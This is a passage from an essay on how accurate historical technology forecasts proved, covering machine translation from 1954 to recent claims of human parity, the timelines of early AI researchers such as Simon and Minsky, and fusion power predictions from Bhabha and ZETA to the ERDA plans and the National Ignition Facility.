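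The committee compared some of the 1954 sentences with output from 1964 and noted that the older ones read better. Hutchins thinks this is unfair to the newer systems, because they had to work on unprepared text and two of them were still experimental. But the comparison does show how little the demonstration had revealed about ordinary text. Pierce made the same point in a statement quoted at the front of the report: "small-scale experiments and work with miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive".

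ALPAC still wanted the government to support linguistics as a science and practical aids for human translators, and Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computer-based research on language. But people remembered the verdict on machine translation. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". Some groups, including Harvard's, had already closed. A few kept going, including the one at the University of Texas, which continued until 1975.

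ALPAC probably set American research back some years, but a defender of the 1954 forecasters could not easily blame it for all of the long delay that seemed to prove it right. Work continued in Europe, Japan and Canada without reaching human quality, and the methods that eventually succeeded needed far more computing power and digital text than anyone had in the 1960s.

### Learning from translations

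For two decades after ALPAC, most systems still used rules and dictionaries written by hand. One of them came directly from Dostert's project. Peter Toma left Georgetown in 1962 and developed a system that grew into SYSTRAN, which the Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission in 1976. In December 1997 the search engine AltaVista put SYSTRAN on the web as Babel Fish, and anyone online could translate a page for free, though the results were often comical.

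By then Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM had found a different approach. Between 1988 and 1993 they built a system from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. They didn't specify which French words meant which English ones, so the program began by treating every word in a French sentence as equally likely to match every word in its English counterpart. It then raised the probabilities of pairs that occurred together more often across many sentences, matched the words again, and repeated the process until the probabilities stabilized.

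To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* that gave the highest value of

P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The first term is the probability that someone would write that English sentence, which the program estimated from English text. This term favoured fluent English. The second is the probability of the French sentence given the English one, which the program estimated from the matched translations, and it favoured English sentences with the right meaning.

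In 1954 Garvin chose every tag himself, and each new word meant more work for a linguist. A statistical system improved when its builders gave it more translated text. It could also use several clues at once, whereas the 1954 program based each decision on one tag on a neighbouring word. Google launched its own statistical service in April 2006, and ten years later the company said more than 500 million people used it.

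Statistical systems still put sentences together from short phrases, so they often lost the connection between distant words. Neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions of numerical settings until the output improves, largely overcame this problem. They represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism called attention, which lets a network weigh every word of the source sentence as it produces each word of the translation. When Google began to switch to neural translation in 2016, its researchers reported that the new system made 60 percent fewer errors than the old one, though they tested it on simple, isolated sentences. A year later another Google team built the transformer, a network based entirely on attention, and tried it first on translation.

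Large language models use the same design but learn from enormous amounts of text of all kinds, most of it not translated. They can process a whole document, and in learning to predict text they pick up much about the world, including which things fit inside others. They usually interpret "pen" correctly as a playpen in the sentence about John's toy box. That proves little by itself, because the sentence has been famous for decades and was almost certainly in the models' training data. But they also interpret most new sentences of the same kind correctly.

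Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation needs knowledge of the world, and that nobody would supply it by writing an encyclopedia for the machine. He was wrong to assume that someone would have to write it. He was also suspicious of the statistical approach that eventually worked. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) contains a section criticising "the overestimation of statistics", which was fair at a time when a computer could hold only a tiny sample of a language. His modest claim about the foreseeable future held for at least half a century, but his stronger claim of "no imaginable program" has proved wrong.

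ALPAC made no such claim about the problem, so it had less to get wrong. It judged the systems of its day and declined to predict when better ones would come. But it misjudged demand, because it considered only what American scientists and officials needed to read, mostly in Russian, and overlooked what businesses and the public might do with translation that cost almost nothing.

### Claims of human parity

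In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their neural system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They meant that bilingual raters, scoring one sentence at a time, gave the system and professional translators scores that did not differ significantly.

The Microsoft result was real progress, but it showed parity only on an easy test. Two groups of researchers soon re-examined the same output. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed it to professional translators, who had no clear preference when judging the accuracy of single sentences but preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. A sentence can seem fine alone but call a person by a different name than the previous sentence did. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which made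 them easier to translate back. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translators did better.

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has since made its tests harder. For 2025, Tom Kocmi and colleagues chose difficult passages, gave the systems whole documents and had professional annotators mark the errors. Their report, *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, placed Google's general-purpose language model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for most of the language pairs that people judged. The human translation shared the top group in some pairs and ranked below the best systems in others.

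Professionals can do better than a single commissioned translation, so beating one is a weaker result than it sounds. But the models in that test dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better. The best systems now seem to translate ordinary prose in widely used languages about as well as a competent professional. The case that they match professionals is much weaker for languages with little digital text and for literature.

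### Three dates for success

How far off the 1954 forecast was depends on which of these achievements counts as solving machine translation. The table measures every interval from January 1954.

| Reading of "solved" | Date | Promised interval | Realised interval | Realised ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough technical translation in regular use | February 1964 | 3–5 years | 10 years | 2 to 3 |
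| Free online translation good enough for the public | April 2006 | 3–5 years | 52 years | 10 to 17 |
| Quality equal to a professional's, across languages and kinds of text | Not yet, as of October 2026 | 3–5 years | More than 72 years | At least 14 to 24 |

The middle date is the most arbitrary. Someone who thinks Babel Fish was good enough would choose 1997, and someone who trusted machine translation only once it used neural networks would choose 2016, so the interval could be anything from 43 to 62 years. A reader who accepts the WMT results in major languages as sufficient would end the last row in 2025, after 71 years.

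Dostert's forecast is closest to the first row, since he spoke of "important functional areas" and not of translation as a whole. Counting from the autumn of 1956, when his project was properly funded, the interval shrinks to a little over seven years, and he was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5. But he also said "several languages", and the Air Force machine handled only Russian. If several languages are required, the interval from 1954 is at least 22 years, because the European Commission began using SYSTRAN in 1976 for English to French and added other pairs soon afterwards. Carroll's students also found that the machines of 1964 could not produce the clear, complete statements Dostert had called for in 1955.

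Sheridan promised that within five years a machine would translate whole Russian books. His forecast belongs in one of the lower rows, where the error is at least five times that in the first row.

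## Forecasts by the first AI researchers, 1957 to 1973

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, his co-author on some of the first AI programs. They published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon listed language translation among the projects under way, although the earlier of Dostert's two dates had already passed.

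Operations researchers use mathematics to plan things like factory schedules. Simon said their methods worked on problems that could be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, but that most of an executive's decisions were not of that kind. He believed computers could now tackle the rest with heuristics, rules of thumb that often find a solution but do not guarantee one. He admitted that there were very few successful programs so far. One could tell the letters O and A apart, one found proofs in logic, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could handle the rudiments of chess. He based four predictions for the next ten years on these programs and the speed of the research.

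### Four predictions for 1967

By the November 1967 deadline, none of the four predictions had clearly come true. The first was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who read about the program behind this prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Seven years after the deadline, IEEE Spectrum (1974) reported only a "class B" program, about the level of a decent club player.

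Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) dates the success of Simon's chess forecast to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov over six games. That was almost forty years after Simon's talk, about four times as long as he had predicted. The match was not for the world title, which no computer has ever held, but Simon had allowed for rules that excluded computers. Someone who thinks one narrow win proves little could instead use 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik, which would make the interval nearly five times as long as predicted.

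Simon's second prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". His evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that he, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written to prove theorems in symbolic logic. It proved one theorem more elegantly than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had, and Russell was delighted. But according to Fandom, a wiki, a journal rejected the new proof because the theorem was elementary and already known. The proof therefore did not fulfil Simon's prediction, which required the theorem itself to be important and new.

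In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem was important, but the two men devised the proof and the computer checked the cases. In 1996 a program by William McCune found its own proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that good mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years, though few people outside the subject had heard of it. By October 2026 AI systems had produced new proofs on questions that specialists had long pursued, although mathematicians had not yet checked all the proofs. Counting from 1957, the forecast therefore took 19, 39 or about 69 years to come true, depending on which result is accepted. One could still object that the computers did not quite discover the theorems they proved, because people chose most of the questions.

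The third prediction was that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting. Simon didn't say how many critics had to agree, so when the prediction came true is largely a matter of opinion. One candidate is 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and most of them thought the one by David Cope's program was the real Bach. But they were not critics, and the program had built its piece out of patterns in Bach's own scores. People now listen to a great deal of computer-generated music, but that doesn't show what critics think of it.

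The last prediction, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote it, was that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) explained that a program used as a theory should predict which of a series of mathematical problems a person will solve, and how long each will take relative to the others. A psychologist can then compare the prediction with what people do.

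Psychologists disliked the idea, and so did some mathematicians. Fifteen years later Newell (1972) complained that experimental psychologists were still going from one phenomenon to the next, producing a "flurry of experiments" on each. Some psychologists write their theories as programs, and many more describe memory in terms borrowed from computing, such as storage and retrieval. Even if those descriptions are generously counted as qualitative statements about programs, they do not make up most theories in a field that also studies personality, child development and mental illness, so this prediction has not come true after almost 69 years.

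### Good's range and Minsky's generation

Simon also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people do "in a visible future". I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking, was more exact. Muehlhauser quotes Good's 1959 guess that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is about 13 to 30 years, or between 1972 and 1989.

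Good's range applied only if someone built the brain within a hundred years, which he thought only "odds on", meaning more likely than not. He was therefore much less sure than the range alone suggests. If nobody builds such a brain by 2059, the range doesn't apply. If somebody does, or if today's systems already count, the range was too early. He didn't say how likely the true date was to fall inside the range, so there is no way to tell how surprised he should have been.

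Unusually, he kept making forecasts. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest scientific problems would exist by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved sixteen years in eight years. The "moving horizon" account of AI forecasts, in which the predicted date stays the same distance ahead, would suggest 1986. He seems to have noticed that the problem was harder than he had thought, though he still did not allow enough time.

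Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. In 1967 he went further, saying he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and he missed it badly. It is less clear whether his forecast has come true since. Language models can now attempt most kinds of intellectual work and do much of it well, so a defender could say that few compartments of intellect remain beyond machines. On that reading, the forecast took a little under sixty years to come true, about twice as long as he promised. Someone who takes "substantially solved" to mean a machine that can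 replace a person in any intellectual job would say that it is still unfulfilled.

### Two quotations that need their context

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser checked the original and found that Simon immediately went on to describe the jobs people would keep. Simon expected people to do best at work in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and at some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

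Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can do the bookkeeping of ten people but the digging of only two. An employer with a limited number of machines should use them for bookkeeping and hire people to dig, even though the machines are better at both. Simon could therefore consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have jobs.

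Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in expert surveys usually means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Simon evidently did not expect machines to be cheaper everywhere, so he was not forecasting HLMI. Even in context, though, his claim that the technology would be capable of any work by 1980 was wrong. His list of the jobs that would be left to people has proved much more accurate, since most diggers still have human drivers.

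In November 1970 Life magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky immediately denied it in a long rebuttal, and decades later he said that Darrach had made the quotation up.

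There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky's account of what he did believe is harder to check. He remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of McCarthy saying anything similar is from 1977, and the earliest of Minsky repeating it is from 1981. By then both men had seen a decade of disappointments. A fair list of failed forecasts should leave out the "three to eight years" forecast and keep the "generation" one, which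 Minsky published under his own name.

### What the rest of the field expected

Other scientists of equal standing disagreed with Simon, Good and Minsky. At a discussion in 1961, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times faster than a 704. He was more willing to bet that a 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, asked him, "Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

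The best evidence about the wider field is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in Nature. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27 percent said twenty years or less, 32 percent said twenty to fifty, and 42 percent said more than fifty. (Presumably the total is 101 because of rounding.)

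Michie printed the survey results as a graph and said almost nothing about how the 67 respondents were chosen. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says almost all of them expected to wait more than twenty years, which does not fit well with Muehlhauser's 27 percent. The disagreement may be over whether "20 years" meant at most twenty or roughly twenty. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected to wait thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were.

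Still, even a rough survey shows that most of the field did not share Minsky's timetable in 1972. Grace puts the median answer at fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of surveys from 2005 to 2015. She counts 63 answers, while the database usually cited for the field's early optimism contains eleven other predictions from before 1980. Those eleven were public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than answers given in private.

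This does not show that the field avoided overoptimism. When Grace wrote in 2015, only the 27 percent had turned out to be wrong. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, and unless the first chatbots that year already had the intelligence of a human adult, 59 percent of the respondents were too early. Some missed by a few years and others by more than thirty, so it would be misleading to say they all made Minsky's mistake. The other 42 percent are not wrong so far, but it is hard to give them much credit for accuracy because "more than fifty years" includes "never".

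The poll also came too late to show what people had expected in 1957. By 1972 the respondents had seen Simon's deadline pass and the ALPAC report on translation come out, and some had probably revised their views. The whole field may have been wildly overoptimistic in the late 1950s, but the evidence for this is a few published statements from the people most eager to make them.

### Dreyfus and the first step

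The RAND Corporation hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the research that Newell and Simon were doing there. According to Brey (2001), he got the job through his brother, a computer specialist at RAND. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown computers could solve certain problems but had learned nothing about intelligence itself. They objected strongly to the report.

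Dreyfus thought that researchers had moved from early successes to a general conviction by assuming that harder forms of intelligent behaviour differed from the simple forms they had already programmed only in being more complicated. If so, the simple programs were a first step, and more work of the same kind would eventually produce the rest. But if harder forms need something different in kind, the early programs are not a step towards them. IEEE Spectrum later reported that one critic compared this reasoning to that of a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon.

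Michie gives a puzzle that shows how this can happen. Cut two opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and try to cover them with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. A program that tries every arrangement will do well on a tiny board, but a full board has an enormous number of arrangements, and a larger one is hopeless. A person can solve the puzzle for any size by noticing that opposite corners are the same colour. On the full board, removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino covers one of each, so no arrangement works. Making the program faster would never have led it to use colour. Michie wrote that nobody had yet built a program that could find such a way of looking at a problem for itself.

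Dreyfus named three human abilities that he thought the programs lacked. "Fringe consciousness" is the vague awareness that lets a chess player sense that one side of the board is weak without checking every move. "Essence/accident discrimination" means telling the features that matter from those that don't. "Ambiguity tolerance" means understanding a sentence well enough without first eliminating every other meaning, as readers do with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen. He wrote that progress on activities requiring these abilities "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

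Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's report unconvincing, partly because Dreyfus was a philosopher in the tradition of Heidegger. After reading it, he thought Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI methods of the 1960s, "for roughly the right reasons". The field had run into the difficulties Dreyfus described. Muehlhauser also found that AI researchers mostly ignored the report, and that those who replied often misrepresented it in ways anyone could detect by checking the original. He never wrote out his case in detail, and he admits that, with fifty years of hindsight, he can't know how the report would have struck a reader in 1965.

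One of the more careful replies was *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long attack by Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT. Papert accused Dreyfus of concluding that no program could do something because he couldn't imagine how one would. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to Bar-Hillel's "no imaginable program". Dreyfus had a strong case against the programs of his day, which followed rules written by people. But he often stated it as a case against digital computers in general, which was much harder to support.

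Deep Blue, an ordinary digital computer, beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, with nothing like fringe consciousness. Dreyfus was wrong to think that chess at that level required it. But many early researchers had believed that finding the essence of great chess would also reveal the core of human thought, and Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. Simon's first prediction therefore came true in a way that supported the "first step" objection.

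Neural networks have since done much of what Dreyfus thought impossible. Language models, which run on digital chips, pick out what matters in a document and cope with ambiguous sentences. His defenders can answer that a neural network learns from examples instead of following written rules, and that its designers took the original idea from the brain, so he was right about the kind of change that was needed. In 1961 Shannon had suggested, more carefully, that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had a describable job and large groups of components worked together. This reasonably describes a neural network, although Shannon was thinking of hardware and today's engineers build the networks in software.

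The "first step" objection is still worth raising about any demonstration, but the answer depends on the method. The rule-based programs of the 1960s mostly broke down when researchers gave them larger problems. Neural networks have improved over several years as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, often becoming able to do tasks that smaller versions could not. This is evidence of a continuous path, which Simon did not have in 1957, but it does not show how far the path goes.

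### Caution after 1973

The British government's research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) included a chapter on "Past Disappointments". Britain then stopped funding AI research at all but two universities, and the American defence research agency also cut its spending on AI. Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, remembered finding MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" in 1974. When he returned a few years later as a graduate student, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

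Researchers became more reluctant to name a date for human-level AI. Of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three were made between 1971 and 1992, and all three tried to estimate when computers would match the brain's processing power. In 1977, McCarthy estimated that human-level AI would take five to five hundred years, and he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins" before it needed a large project.

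They were less cautious about products. A 1974 article in IEEE Spectrum described a Delphi study of 41 AI experts, who expected prototypes of an automatic medical diagnostician by about 1980, a robot tutor by the early 1980s and a typewriter that took dictation as accurately as a human typist by the mid-1980s. The article gave these dates while acknowledging that people tend to overestimate what is possible in the near future, and it listed unsolved problems in perception, language and reasoning. The experts had expected the dictation typewriter in about 11 years, but Microsoft researchers first claimed to match professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in 2016, about 42 years after the article.

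The next boom, in the early 1980s, was also about products. Companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser found little sign that the boom's promoters promised human-level intelligence, but some of the older researchers thought even the narrower claims were excessive. At a panel discussion in 1984, Drew McDermott warned his colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter". Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory, had already told Fortune magazine that the habit of overpromising began when money was hard to get and researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

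## Fusion power since 1955

Simon and Minsky had no agreed way to measure how far they were from a thinking machine. Physicists have had a way to measure how far they are from fusion power since the 1950s. Their results have improved enormously by that measure, but their predictions of when fusion power would arrive have been no more reliable than Simon's and Minsky's predictions.

A fusion power station has to join light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), and turn the heat they release into electricity. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel must reach about 100 million degrees, be dense enough for frequent collisions and lose its heat slowly. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most designs hold the plasma with magnetic fields, and others crush a small capsule of fuel with lasers. *Scientific gain*, written Q, is the fusion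 energy released divided by the energy that reaches the fuel to heat it. *Net electricity* means the whole station produces more electricity than it uses, which is much harder. For example, if the heating equipment draws 25 units of electricity to get 10 units into the fuel, and Q is 2, the fuel releases 20 units. Adding the 10 units that heated the fuel gives the station 30 units of heat, from which it can make about 12 units of electricity. That is about half of what it used, even though Q is well above 1.

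### Bhabha's two decades

Homi Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on 8 August 1955 (Governance Now, *Homi Bhabha*). He predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as "useful electric power" by 1975 and added that Bhabha considered his prediction conservative.

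Time's version of the forecast is still unfulfilled after 71 years, but Bhabha's own wording is much easier to satisfy. In 1958, three years after he spoke, a machine at Los Alamos called Scylla I produced the first clear controlled fusion reactions in a hot gas, though they released very little energy. Bhabha had encouraged his audience by pointing out that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old. Fission had gone quickly from a laboratory reactor to power stations, but it was only one precedent, and a fusion reactor, unlike a fission reactor, needs fuel hotter than the sun.

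### ZETA

In January 1958 Britain seemed to have beaten Bhabha's deadline by 17 years. Physicists at Harwell, the government's atomic research laboratory, had built ZETA, then the largest fusion experiment in the world. It was a ring-shaped metal tube filled with thin deuterium gas. A huge pulse of current around the ring heated the gas, and the current's magnetic field squeezed it away from the walls.

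Soon after ZETA started in August 1957, the team detected neutrons. Two deuterium nuclei give off a neutron about half the time when they fuse, so this was the hoped-for sign of fusion. The team also estimated the temperature from the light the gas emitted. An atom's motion slightly shifts the colour of its light, and atoms move faster in a hotter gas, so each colour spreads over a wider band. The spread suggested a temperature of up to five million degrees. A gas that hot should have produced roughly as many neutrons as the team counted, so two seemingly independent measurements agreed.

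Sir John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, presented the results to 400 reporters. According to *Sixty years ago*, a short history from the international fusion project ITER, they pressed him until he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. The Daily Sketch announced "A Sun of our own!" Pease (2008) recalls in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'* that most papers promised electricity from fusion in twenty years. A few days later, a member of Parliament asked for an official paper on the "successful experiment at Harwell in fusing hydrogen atoms" (Hansard, 1958).

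But deuterium can give off neutrons without being hot. The squeezed current was unstable, and where it kinked and broke up, strong electric fields accelerated a few nuclei to high speed, and some of these hit other nuclei and fused. Cockcroft was therefore literally right that the neutrons came from fusion, but it was the wrong kind for a power station. Most fast nuclei flying through a cooler gas slow down before they fuse, and a bigger machine wastes energy in the same way, whereas a little more heating produces far more fusion if the whole gas is hot.

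Basil Rose, a physicist at Harwell, worked out how to test whether the neutrons came from heat. In a hot gas the nuclei move in all directions, so the neutrons should have the same average energy whichever way they leave. Rose compared neutrons leaving along the current with neutrons leaving against it and found that their energies differed. In May 1958 the Atomic Energy Authority admitted that at least 95 percent of the neutrons had not come from heat. The unstable current that produced them had also made the gas turbulent, and turbulence spreads the colours of a gas's light just as heat does, so the temperature measurement was wrong too.

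Igor Kurchatov, who led Soviet atomic research, had warned the team about misleading neutrons of this kind in a 1956 lecture at Harwell. *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) also describes a 1949 experiment at Liverpool in which two physicists passed 100 sparks through deuterium and found a few neutrons. They found the same number with ordinary hydrogen and concluded that they had been counting background radiation. That check would not have caught the mistake at Harwell, because the neutrons there did come from deuterium. R. S. Pease, a later director of Britain's fusion laboratory, wrote in the foreword to the same history that "the excitement of the research overrode the judgement of the commanders".

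The 1954 translation demonstration used material its builders had prepared, whereas ZETA's builders reported a real measurement and explained it wrongly. Their own laboratory found the error within four months. Cockcroft was 90 percent confident, and a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong one time in ten at that level, so this one miss is weak evidence that he was badly calibrated. The newspapers' forecast of twenty years is harder to defend because it assumed ZETA had shown that the basic method worked. After May, there was little reason to expect a power station by 1978.

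### Five dates and five budgets

The American government made a much more careful forecast in July 1976. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), set out five schedules, called "Logics", that tied the date of a demonstration power station to the program's annual funding.

| Schedule | Demonstration station | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
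|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II. Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower program would save no money overall, because the government would have to pay the laboratories for more years. The planners also allowed for surprises in the physics. Their plan included a 1979 review of the tokamak, a ring-shaped Soviet design that had overtaken machines like ZETA. On the Logic III budget, the station would open in 1995 if the tokamak did well in the review and in 2005 if it did badly. The planners noted that funding was "finally decided by others".

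Congress gave magnetic fusion far less than Logic III required. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists the actual budgets, along with a price index that converts them to 1978 dollars, the same units as the plan.

| Fiscal year | Logic III budget | Actual budget | Actual as share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $332 million | 81% |
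| 1982 | $755 million | $328 million | 43% |
| 1988 | $879 million | $196 million | 22% |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $166 million | 16% |
| 1978–1998 | $15.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 30% |

Adjusted for inflation, spending peaked in 1977, the year before the plan's budgets began. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, reports that the administration chose a slower pace. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target year for a demonstration reactor, but did not appropriate the money the law authorised.

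It is therefore misleading to say that the 1998 forecast failed. ERDA's claim was that a station could run in 1998 if the government paid a stated amount each year. The government did not pay it, so the lack of a station in 1998 neither confirms nor refutes the claim. But anyone who repeated "1998" without the budgets was making a different forecast, and that one was wrong. To get an unconditional forecast from ERDA's, one also has to estimate the chance of the money:

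P(station by 1998) = P(station | money) × P(money) + P(station | no money) × P(no money).

Suppose a planner gave the station a 60 percent chance of being ready by 1998 with full funding and no chance without it, and Congress had a 10 percent chance of funding it in full. Even if the planner was right about the engineering, the probability of a station by 1998 was only 6 percent.

Actual spending came closest to Logic I. ERDA warned that at that pace "a practical fusion power system might never be built", and nobody has built one. The planners deserve only a little credit, because "might never" also allowed for success.

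This arguably lets forecasters off too easily. Governments seldom pay for everything scientists ask for, so anyone who makes a date depend on a large enough budget can never be proved wrong. But the forecasts can still be checked for the parts of the plan that received funding. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, which ERDA expected to start in mid-1981. It started about 18 months late, in December 1982. According to Rowberg, Congress also expected it to reach a Q of 1. Its best result, in 1994, was a little over a quarter of that, and it closed in 1997.

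ERDA's cost estimates also look too low. The planners allowed $1.2 billion to build the demonstration station, perhaps $5–6 billion in today's money. ITER, the experimental reactor that seven partners are building in France, will cost more than €20 billion and will not generate electricity. Its first experiments with deuterium and tritium were due in 2035 under the 2016 schedule and in 2039 under the 2024 schedule, even though its members had already committed to paying for the project. Lack of money probably explains much of the delay since 1976, but the Logic III budget seems unlikely to have produced a working station by 1998.

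Official American timelines for fusion power varied more than the joke that it is always thirty years away suggests. The target was 20 years away in 1980, but by 1984 the Department of Energy spoke of 40 to 50 years. In 1990 its advisers recommended aiming for commercial fusion in 2025, and the department kept that date until 1995, when the budget was much too small to meet it.

### A measure that kept improving

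The physicists' measure goes back to John Lawson, the co-author of the British history, who worked out in 1955 what a fusion plasma must achieve. A plasma keeps itself hot if its own reactions heat it at least as fast as it loses heat. Let *n* be its density, *T* its temperature and *τ* its confinement time, roughly how long it would take to cool if the heating stopped. At the temperatures a reactor would use, fusion heating is roughly proportional to *n*²*T*², since every nucleus needs another to collide with and hotter nuclei fuse more readily. The plasma stores heat in proportion to *nT*, so it loses heat in proportion to *nT*/*τ*. The heating therefore keeps up when

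*n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ a constant.

The left side is the fusion triple product. For deuterium and tritium, the constant is about 3 × 10²¹ when density is in particles per cubic metre, time in seconds and temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one kiloelectronvolt is about ten million degrees).

The Soviet T-3 tokamak reached something like 10¹⁷ in the late 1960s. In 1996 a Japanese tokamak, JT-60U, reached 1.5 × 10²¹, over ten thousand times as high, which works out to a doubling about every two years. Anyone who extended that trend in 1996 would have expected a self-heating plasma around 1998, the same year as ERDA's station. Thirty years later, JT-60U's figure still appears to be the record for a magnetic machine.

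One reason is that much of the improvement came from building larger machines. The leading tokamaks of the 1990s were TFTR, JT-60U and the European JET. In 1976, ERDA had already listed TFTR, JET and the original JT-60 as being built or considered. Governments were slow to pay for anything bigger, so progress leveled off.

A fusion power station needs more than a high triple product. ERDA counted 21 areas of work, four in physics and the rest in engineering, including materials, maintenance, tritium handling and cost. The walls have to survive years of neutron bombardment, and the station has to make its own tritium from lithium because very little exists in nature. The station can't open until all of this work is done, and a rising triple product is almost no help in predicting how long the other work will take.

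The National Ignition Facility in California first achieved a Q above 1 on 5 December 2022. Its 192 lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a capsule of fuel, which released 3.15 megajoules, so Q was about 1.5. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A power station could have made about 1.3 megajoules of electricity from the fusion energy, less than half a percent of what the lasers had drawn. In April 2025 the laboratory got 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a Q of 4.1, which would still return only about 1 percent of the electricity used. Newer lasers are much more efficient, but a power station would have to fire them several times a second, all day. The laboratory had planned to achieve ignition by the autumn of 2012, three and a half years after completing the machine, but needed another ten years.

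### Company deadlines

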